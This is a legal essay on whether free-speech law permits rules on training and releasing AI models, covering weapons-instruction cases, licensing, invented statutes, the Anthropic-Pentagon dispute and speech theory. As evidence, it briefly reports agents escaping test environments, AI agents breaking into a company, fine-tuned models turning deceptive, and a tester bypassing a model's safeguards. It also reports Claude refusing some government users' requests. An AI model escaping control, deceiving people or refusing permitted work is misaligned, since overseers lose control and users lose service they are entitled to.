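The justices also avoided the issue that matters most for AI. The government also worried that China would covertly manipulate what TikTok's users saw, which sounds much more like a concern about content. The Court did not decide whether it was, because it found that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. Justice Neil Gorsuch had "serious reservations" about calling the law content-neutral, but he voted to uphold it because he considered the interest compelling and the remedy well tailored.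 The appeals court had upheld the law while assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so a security law can survive even the hardest test.

The Court's point about escaping a law by changing one's speech is a useful test for AI rules. A developer cannot get under a limit of 10^26 operations by making its model more polite or more conservative, but if a law bans models that explain how to make nerve gas, the developer can comply by changing the model's answers.

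### Whether a weapons rule is about content

Opponents of AI restrictions argue that this second kind of law is based on content and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* says more generally that restrictions on AI use may be unconstitutional because they regulate speech by its content. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, adds that outputs are information, which the public has a right to receive. Applied to weapons, the argument is that an official tests a model by asking it questions and grading the answers, so the model fails because of the information in its answers, and the harm comes from someone learning that information.

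*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) strongly supports this argument. Federal law forbids giving "material support", including training, to groups the government has designated as foreign terrorist organisations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and asked for the *O'Brien* test. The Supreme Court refused because the plaintiffs wanted to support the groups by speaking to them, and whether they broke the law depended on what they said. They could not teach a specific skill or pass on specialised knowledge, but they could share general knowledge. A ban on models that give real help with weapons would distinguish between specialised and general knowledge in almost the same way.

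Suppose a statute bans the release of any model that gives people substantially more help in making a mass-casualty weapon than they could get elsewhere. Three kinds of model could violate it:

- **A chatbot** explains to a novice how to grow and spread a virus. A court would probably call the ban content-based here, because the danger lies in the explanation.
- **A protein-design model** produces a sequence for a new toxin, which a laboratory machine can then make. The sequence is closer to a component than to an explanation, so the *O'Brien* test is more plausible.
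- **An agent** orders the materials, runs the laboratory equipment or disables a water plant's safety controls. It acts on the world by sending commands to machines, and the *O'Brien* test fits well.

A legislature would be wise to address instructions and actions in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down one clause and keep the other.

The clause on chatbots might well survive strict scrutiny too. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, but the government would have difficulty showing that no milder rule would work. A company could filter its product's answers and give vetted vaccine researchers fuller access. Firms that make DNA to order could screen their customers. Prosecutors could charge whoever builds a weapon. Each option has gaps, since users can strip the filter from an open-weight model, a customer can look for a DNA firm that does not screen, and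 a prosecution after an attack comes too late. Even so, the government would have to show why these measures together are not enough.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of AI licensing, argues that a court might find that a rule on bioweapon instructions restricts content. Mark and Scher expect that the court could still uphold the rule, and cite the Supreme Court's remark in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that narrow tailoring does not have to be perfect. Comparing a model's instructions with what people could find elsewhere would matter a great deal, because it keeps the ban from covering models that only repeat a biology textbook. A ban on models that "discuss dangerous pathogens" would cover medical students' revision questions and would almost certainly fail in court.

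### What the dangerous-information cases allow

Governments can punish some dangerous speech without satisfying strict scrutiny, but the categories are narrow. The best known comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech that hinted at revenge. A state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that explains a laboratory technique is not advocating crime, and an attack with a weapon that takes months to build is unlikely to be imminent. If *Brandenburg* were the only exception, the Constitution would protect nearly all weapons instructions.

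Courts have treated instructions differently when the person giving them means to help a criminal. In 1993 a contract killer murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland after following advice in *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Press. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue. It held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that aids and abets murder, even if the publisher never met the murderer. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to assist criminals and knew that some would use the book, and almost no AI developer would concede the same.

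A general-purpose model also differs from a murder manual because most of its users want something innocent. The Supreme Court gave weight to a similar point in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), when it rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by hosting the group's material. The companies had treated the group much like any other user. The case interpreted a statute rather than the First Amendment, but it suggests that knowing some customers are dangerous is not the same as helping them commit a crime. A developer that releases a model after its own tests show the model can guide a novice through making a virus would be somewhat closer to Paladin, the manual's publisher, because it would know about the specific danger, though it still would not want to help anyone cause harm.

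Congress followed the logic of *Rice* in a 1999 law on instructions for bombs and weapons of mass destruction. The law applies to people who intend the information to help with a violent federal crime, or who know that the person they are teaching plans one. It does not ban publishing the information as such.

*Humanitarian Law Project* goes further, because the plaintiffs had peaceful aims. They wanted to teach Kurdish and Tamil groups, both designated as terrorist organisations, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Court upheld the ban as applied to them, reasoning that any training could free up a group's resources or lend it legitimacy. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack. But the law covered only support given knowingly to a designated group and in coordination with it. People could still say anything they liked on their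 own, and the Court did not suggest that Congress could restrict that too. A developer that trained a model for a terrorist group would be breaking this law, but one that offers a chatbot to the public mostly serves people it does not know and is not coordinating with.

The government's most dramatic precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified sources. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment someone creates it. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He applied a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. That test allows a court to block publication only if it is sure to cause "direct,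 immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government dropped the *Progressive* case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

*Progressive* shows that a judge may suppress technical information to prevent a catastrophe, but the decision binds no other court. It also concerned one article whose contents the judge could read. A model can produce countless answers, only a tiny share of which might help with a weapon, so the case supports restricting those answers more than restricting the model. Its outcome also shows that stopping one publisher achieves little if others have the same information. Regulators would likewise achieve little by restricting one model if comparable open weights are available abroad.

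Salib and colleagues say that the hazardous abilities covered by SB 1047 would "almost certainly" fall into an unprotected category, such as speech integral to crime or speech that assists foreign terrorists. That is too confident, because those categories require a link to a particular crime or group, and an ability that nobody has yet misused has no such link. The cases on those categories help the government more as examples of serious danger justifying a narrow restriction.

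### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

Requiring a licence does not automatically violate free speech. A newspaper's building permit, for example, is not censorship. A licence becomes a prior restraint when someone needs official permission before engaging in protected expression, so a licence to train or release a model could be a prior restraint if the First Amendment protects that activity. An official who can refuse permission in advance, for reasons nobody can check, may suppress far more speech than a prosecutor who has to persuade a jury afterwards.

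In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out what a licensing system for expression needs. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and Maryland convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Court reversed his conviction because the system lacked three safeguards:

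1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the Constitution does not protect it.
2. Before a judge rules, officials may hold the film up only for a short, fixed time.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Other cases require licensing standards clear enough to limit officials' discretion. The rules are looser for a licence that does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for park events of more than 50 people, without requiring the city to go to court each time it refused a permit. Chicago still needed clear grounds for refusal, and applicants could ask a judge to review its decision.

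Mark and Scher think that a licence for releasing AI models could meet these conditions. They are much more doubtful about classifying AI research as secret, since that would restrain publication directly and face the Pentagon Papers test. Mark (2025), summarising the project in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point because the subject was outside the supervising team's expertise. Their distinction is still sound, because an engineer who writes a paper about a training method is plainly speaking to other people.

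The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 had almost none of these safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. The government said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made the model useful as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

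The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately requires a company to get an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters privately to firms that sell chip technology to China. After Bloomberg published this one, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models enabled. The letter may also have exceeded the department's powers, because a person who sends a prompt over the internet never receives the model itself.

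The government did not have to justify the order to a judge, although *Freedman* puts that burden on it. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued to overturn the order. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the export rules on encryption in the 1990s, argues that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear and fair standards, but accepts that the real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

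Officials can influence a release without issuing an order. In June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it more widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing and that Congress should add public disclosure and access to the courts. A request is harder to challenge than a refused licence because the company has formally agreed to it.

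The emergency powers in section 8 of the proposed FRONTIER Act would come closer to meeting *Freedman*'s requirements, but would not fully meet them. The bill sets a standard, limits how long each order lasts and offers the company a hearing. But the company, rather than the government, would have to start any court case, and a provisional order could last 45 days. In 1971 the Supreme Court gave customs officers 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene pictures. A court that saw section 8 as a safety rule unrelated to content would probably accept the difference. The bill would be more vulnerable if an order rested on what a chatbot tells people.

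### Three invented laws

A legislature could defend each of the three laws on training below as a way to prevent disaster, but courts would probably treat them very differently.

| Invented law | What triggers it | Likely review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law: tell a federal agency about every run above 10^26 operations | The size of a computation | Intermediate at most | Valid |
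| Testing law: no release, or no further training, until the model passes a test for mass-casualty capability | What the model can do or explain | Intermediate for actions, probably strict for explanations | Depends on the test and the procedure |
| Misinformation law: train models not to produce "misinformation" | Whether officials consider a statement false | Strict | Invalid |

#### The reporting law

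A law could require developers to report the size of a training run, its location and who will hold the weights within 30 days of the run's start. It would not restrict training or make developers wait for a response, so it would not be a licence. It would compel a statement, but only a confidential one containing facts about the developer's own operations, the kind of disclosure courts accept most readily.

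The law applies once training uses a set number of computing operations, so it treats left-wing and right-wing models alike. The government has a substantial interest in knowing who is building the most powerful systems and where someone might steal them. Compute is a rough measure of danger, but that imprecision matters little when the law requires developers only to fill out a short form.

A developer might claim that the legislature secretly wanted to influence what models say. xAI made a similar argument against California's training-data law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), xAI pointed to language about biased data, but Judge Bernal found that it came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from legislators or the statute's text. The hypothetical reporting law would be even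 safer from this challenge because it does not require developers to disclose their training data.

Small changes could weaken the free-speech defence of the reporting law. If the developer had to wait for the agency's approval before starting training, the law would become a licensing requirement. If the developer had to report how the model answers questions about abortion, the law would no longer be neutral about content.

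#### The testing law

The level of First Amendment review depends largely on how the safety test works. If examiners put an agent in a simulated power grid to see whether it can cause a blackout, they are measuring conduct, so intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien* should apply. The government should expect strict scrutiny if examiners ask a chatbot about pathogens and grade its answers.

In either case the developer needs permission, so procedure matters. For a test based on answers, the safest design would give the agency two weeks to decide, let the developer go ahead if the agency missed the deadline, and require the agency to prove its case to a judge to refuse permission. The passing standard should be in writing beforehand. As described in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI sets no such standard. The freeze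 on frontier development sought in the suit that Nagle (2026) summarises in *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* would be harder to defend as narrowly tailored, since a harmless but more capable model would have no test to pass.

A developer could object that no current model can pass the required test. Salib and colleagues reply that a demanding test is valid even if it keeps models off the market until safety research improves. They think courts should strike down a test that officials deliberately made impossible, or a policy of rejecting applications without reading them. That distinction is fair under intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny a judge would also ask whether the developer could release the model to vetted users in the meantime.

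The bar on release and the bar on further training need separate defences. Barring release affects people who want to use the model, but it also prevents a danger that nobody can undo once the weights are released. Encode, an AI policy group, republished a comment by Helen Toner of Georgetown University that many of the worst risks come from internal use. She argued that barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the period in which outsiders cannot examine a model. Her objection is strong as a matter of policy but weaker as a constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court repeated in *TikTok* that a government need not address every part of a problem at once.

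A bar on further training affects no listeners yet, which helps the government defend it. But a developer whose model fails the test may need to train it further to remove the dangerous ability or teach it to refuse, and a flat bar would forbid that. To survive even intermediate scrutiny comfortably, the law should allow remedial training in a secure environment and stop only work that makes the model more capable.

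Mark and Scher also object that safety training can change a model in unintended ways. They cite an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A required change could therefore shift how a model talks about politics. The *O'Brien* test allows such side effects as long as the government is not seeking them, though a developer with evidence of a large and consistent political shift would have a better case.

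#### The misinformation law

The misinformation law fails because officials would have to decide which claims are true. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. No majority accepted the government's argument that false statements deserve no protection. Four justices suggested a milder remedy, a public database of medal winners that anyone could use to expose a liar.

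"Misinformation" is a far vaguer category than false claims to hold a medal. Scientists revise their views, and a statement about a new virus may look false in March and true in June. A developer afraid of penalties would train its model to repeat the official position or avoid the subject. Cahill notes that xAI, in its challenge to Colorado's AI Act, claimed that forcing changes to Grok would also burden users' right to receive information. That claim would be much stronger against a law on misinformation than it was against one on discrimination.

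The law would still fail if the state called it a defence against catastrophe. False medical advice could kill many people in a pandemic, so the state might well have a compelling interest in preventing it, but a rule against all misinformation also covers history, economics and gossip. The state could publish its own evidence or require chatbots to show their sources for medical claims, though a source requirement would compel speech and need its own defence. It could also pass narrower laws against fraud, defamation or lying to voters about the date of an election. These laws cover specific lies that cause specific harm, and a court could apply them without asking officials to settle a public debate.

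### Where the government's proof would be weakest

The government needs the most proof to justify restrictions aimed at biological weapons instructions, even though the evidence there is thinnest. Under strict scrutiny, it cannot rely on a plausible worry. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, California cited studies that linked violent video games to aggression in children. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed correlation rather than cause, and wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

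A company challenging a training rule aimed at biological weapons would first cite the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. The government could reply that the trial was small and used older models. It could also cite Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, but that assessment concerns well-resourced attackers, not novices. A rule designed to deny those attackers expert help would also affect legitimate biologists, so the government would need to explain how the biologists could still get that help.

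The evidence of danger is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological instructions. Independent testers have watched models carry out attacks in simulations, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Courts are also most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on cyberattacks, because the model acts on computers instead of informing a reader. A government could therefore defend a testing rule for autonomous hacking more easily than a rule on biological instructions, since it would have better evidence and a lighter legal burden.

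Loss of control falls between the two. In September 2025, Mark and Scher warned that some courts might find this risk too abstract, but judges now have documented cases from 2026 of agents escaping their test environments. The claim that such an escape could kill people on a large scale is still a prediction. The *TikTok* ruling would help Congress here, since it allows reasonable predictions based on substantial evidence.

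Some of the government's best evidence may be secret. The government filed classified material in the *TikTok* case, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record, and Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. The government therefore cannot count on a judge using classified tests of a model's weapons knowledge. But publishing the full results could spread the instructions it wants to suppress. It could instead publish the scores and the method, keep the dangerous answers sealed, and let the company's experts inspect them under a court order.

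The government would also have to show that it had considered milder measures. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a 35-foot exclusion zone around abortion clinics in Massachusetts, partly because the state had not seriously tried less restrictive ways to keep the entrances clear. A developer facing a ban on further training could cite OpenAI's finding that ordinary precautions would have made the July attack much less likely. The government could reply that the September escape happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls. That escape would strongly support compulsory containment, but because it caused no reported harm, it is weak evidence for stopping every large training run.

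## The fear of state censorship through AI rules

A law can pass every constitutional test and still give officials too much influence over what people read. Critics of AI regulation often have this in mind when they call it censorship. They argue that AI models are becoming one of the main places where people look things up. Training largely determines how a model answers a disputed question, so anyone who can set conditions on training can shape what millions of people read. The critics expect governments to use that power first against real dangers such as biological weapons and later against opinions they dislike, so they conclude that governments should not have it at all.

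### How much influence training gives

FIRE, the free-speech group, notes that almost half of American adults use chatbots. Far fewer people get their news from them. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, an international survey, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used a chatbot for news each week. These figures have probably risen since. People who never ask a chatbot about politics may still absorb a political slant from its answers about history or vaccines.

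There is some evidence that slanted models change people's views. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Their posts, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards, leaned towards that answer. The experiment covered only one topic, on which people tend not to hold fixed views, so a model might influence them much less on abortion.

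Security and reporting duties don't give officials this kind of influence over a model's answers, but a duty to make a model "accurate" or "unbiased" could give them a lot of it, much like the hypothetical misinformation law.

### China's content rules

China shows that a government can write political opinions into training. Its 2023 measures on generative AI forbid outputs that incite people to subvert state power, damage the country's image or undermine national unity. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee turned these prohibitions into numerical tests. Its standard told developers to:

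- reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy";
- maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering;
- make sure that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer;
- make sure that it refuses no more than 5% of another set, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes.

The 5% limit on refusals means a company cannot stay out of trouble by having its chatbot decline every political question. The chatbot has to give answers that the authorities accept.

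These restrictions can spread abroad with a model's weights. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, tended to avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the government's position on them. Perplexity, an American search company, then retrained a copy on about 40,000 prompts to remove the censorship and published the result. Open weights let outsiders undo some of a government's restrictions, which is a free-speech reason to be wary of rules against publishing weights.

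China is weaker evidence that a power granted for safety will be extended to opinions, because its government wanted to control political content from the beginning and Chinese developers cannot ask an independent court to strike the rules down. But the standard does show that a law's label guarantees little about what the law covers, since it treats political loyalty as a matter of "security", alongside privacy and discrimination.

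### American officials and model outputs

American officials, including some who oppose most AI regulation, have also tried to influence what models say. On 23 July 2025, the day his administration published its deregulatory AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models must not favour. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

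The order has a reasonable defence, since it applies to what the government buys and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions. The order also cites real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of the American founders. But developers often sell the same model to everyone, so a condition on federal purchases can change what private customers read. The order's definition of neutrality is also not very neutral, because it singles out one side's dogma.

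State officials have gone further. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Such a ranking is an opinion, and Bailey was using a consumer protection law to threaten companies over it.

Democrats have made similar attempts. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own campaign. Governor Newsom promised to make such ads illegal and signed a law on election deepfakes that September. A federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks later. The Biden administration's voluntary guidance on generative AI, published the same summer, listed misinformation and harmful bias among the technology's risks, alongside help with biological weapons. Trump's Action Plan then directed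 the agency that issued the guidance to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its main risk framework. xAI likewise complained that Colorado's AI Act imposed the state's views on a model.

Some requests are easier to defend because they concern facts that anyone can check. In August 2024 five state election officials, four Democrats and a Republican, asked Musk to correct Grok after it gave users false ballot deadlines. The company began sending people with election questions to an official website.

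These episodes are good evidence that officials of both parties want to influence what models say. None of the officials used a law on catastrophic risk, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there has been little time to misuse it.

### Anthropic and the defense department

Anthropic has made the most serious American accusation of this kind, claiming that the Trump administration punished it for its views on military AI. The facts below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

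Defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

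Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the company's refusal on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had stayed silent.

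Lin found that the department had not proved this. In its own memo, the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after the formal designation, an under secretary emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company might sabotage military software. Lin accepted that the department may choose its AI supplier, but she objected to measures that went far beyond that choice.

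On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

Katsas also relied on how Anthropic trains its models. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and he thought the department could reasonably fear that a company able to train its restrictions into a model might cause a "critical defense system" to "fail to engage". Lin had seen less danger in Claude's refusals. The ones she described came from a commercial version at a public health agency, and Anthropic had worked to fix them. She also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing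 its limits on military use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, argued that Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The two rulings disagree more about the government's motive than about the statutes. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that the statute in Lin's ruling requires the supplier to have a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. It held that the other statute does not require one.

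Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) points out that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing its speech. But Hegseth came close to admitting that Anthropic's speech was part of the motive when he denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". His remarks make Lin's reading more convincing for the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. The department's refusal to use Claude in its own systems is easier to explain as a dispute over terms.

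Both rulings remain in force. Lin's permanent injunction covers one designation, while the other still binds defence contractors, according to the National Law Review. The department has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

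The dispute could also discourage AI companies from discussing the dangers of their technology if such warnings can be used against them in court. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses.

### Pressure without a training law

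Officials acted against Anthropic through the government's buying power, public denunciation and procurement laws, not through any statute on AI training. Within days of Trump's post, agencies with no military role, including the Treasury, were dropping Claude. Repealing every safety rule on training would have left all of these methods available.

Many opponents of AI regulation saw the danger. The Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress joined FIRE's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). CCIA, which lobbies to override state AI laws, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket.

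Informal pressure is usually harder to challenge than it was here. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users alleged that Biden administration officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, many of them about Covid-19. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the users could not trace the removals to the officials. Trump and Hegseth announced their reasons publicly, but a more careful official would leave much less evidence.

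A good statute can restrain officials by specifying who may act, on what grounds, and how a judge will review the action. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would partly do this. It probably would not have helped Anthropic, because it limits officials only when they claim an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Pentagon gave a different reason.

A licensing law could make matters worse. Anthropic can survive without military customers, but it would not last long as a frontier developer without permission to train. An official who could withhold that permission could influence a company's opinions without mentioning them. This is the strongest version of the censorship argument, and it counts against licences far more than against a duty to report accidents.

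### Do narrow definitions protect opinions?

Supporters of safety laws reply that a narrow definition of catastrophic risk does not restrict opinions. SB 53's definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developers' control. It excludes information already available in similar form from other public sources. An official could not plausibly use it against a chatbot for criticising immigration policy.

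European definitions are looser. Under the AI Act, systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole". The EU's Code of Practice lists "harmful manipulation" next to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That category clearly covers an automated fraud campaign and, depending on who decides, might also cover a model that is very good at persuading voters.

Courts must also enforce a narrow definition quickly. The statute in Lin's case defined supply-chain risk as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, but Hegseth used it against a domestic company that had openly disagreed with him. Lin's final ruling came six months later. A safety law would protect opinions better if it also gave officials little discretion and companies a fast hearing.

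### Private control and disclosure

A few unelected private developers already decide what the most popular models say about politics, which weakens the idea that people would get unfiltered information if governments stayed away. But this does not justify having officials choose the filter instead. Users who dislike one company's model can switch to another, unless the state imposes the same view on every company. Having few developers also makes censorship easier, because officials have fewer companies to intimidate. Concern about private control is a better argument for competition, open weights and disclosure than for rules on viewpoint.

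Disclosure can help readers without changing a model's output. Someone who knows a chatbot's standing instructions can allow for its slant, and the Knight Institute made a similar case for users' rights in its brief on California's training-data law. California says the law serves an important interest in transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. FIRE objects that such rules may compel speech. An official could also target a published policy on abortion or immigration. Reports about stolen weights or escaped agents carry much less of that risk because they contain no political views.

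### Mill, Meiklejohn and Scanlon

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a true belief becomes a dead dogma if nobody contests it. A government that trained an opinion out of the leading models would do the damage he feared, in millions of private conversations at once. His argument has much less force for step-by-step weapons instructions, which few people need to test an opinion. Mill also thought that the state could punish someone for telling an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house that corn dealers starve the poor, although newspapers should be free to print the same claim.

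The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn justified free speech by its role in self-government. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), he compared a democracy to a town meeting, where the chair may limit how long people talk but may not exclude a view. On this theory, a model's answers about elections and public policy deserve strong protection, while a protein model's outputs deserve little. Amodei's public case against mass surveillance deserves more protection than either. The theory also supports safety disclosure, because voters cannot judge AI policy if only the developers know what their models have done.

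In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), T. M. Scanlon argued that a state may not restrict speech merely because it could persuade people of something false, or persuade them that a harmful act is worth doing, since autonomous people have to weigh such claims for themselves. He treated speech that gives people the means to do harm differently. If an inventor discovered how to make nerve gas from household ingredients, Scanlon thought, the law could plainly stop him from handing out the recipe. By the same reasoning, a state could require developers to train models not to supply that recipe, but could not require them to train models not to defend civil disobedience. Scanlon later decided that his principle was too rigid, but the distinction between persuading and equipping people remains useful.

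All three theories concern ideas and the people who hear them, so they give a developer a strong objection to a training rule that would change which ideas people can find, but almost none to a rule that requires a secure test environment. Mill and Scanlon also give readers a reason to distrust a hidden slant, whether a government or a company put it there.

### The European approach

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", but lets states limit it for listed aims, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. Any limit must have a clear basis in law, pursue one of those aims and be "necessary in a democratic society", which means it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to that need. The EU has not joined the Convention, but its own Charter of Fundamental Rights offers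 equivalent protection, so the AI Act has to pass a similar test.

The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on AI training. A developer might find it easier there than in America to show that the right to free expression covers training. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to receive Soviet television with a satellite dish, and the court held that Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, covers the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as its content. A judge could extend that reasoning to computation, though training is less directly connected to an audience than satellite reception is.

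The developer would then find it harder to defeat a moderate safety rule, because European judges weigh the rule's burden against its purpose instead of first choosing between a strict and a lenient legal test. A duty to isolate agents during testing would probably be upheld, because it restricts expression very little and prevents real intrusions. A long ban on large training runs would need much stronger evidence, including evidence that containment was not enough.

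This flexibility can also permit direct censorship. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July as a proportionate response to propaganda for the war. An American court would be very unlikely to accept a ban based so openly on what a broadcaster said.

The European Court of Human Rights does stop some excessive censorship. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), Turkish authorities had blocked all of Google Sites to reach one website accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder, which also made a doctoral student's unrelated academic site unreachable. The court found a violation of Article 10 because Turkish law did not clearly authorise such a broad block and the judges who ordered it had not considered a narrower one. A regulator that shut down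 an entire model because of one kind of answer would have to explain why it could not have restricted only that kind of answer.
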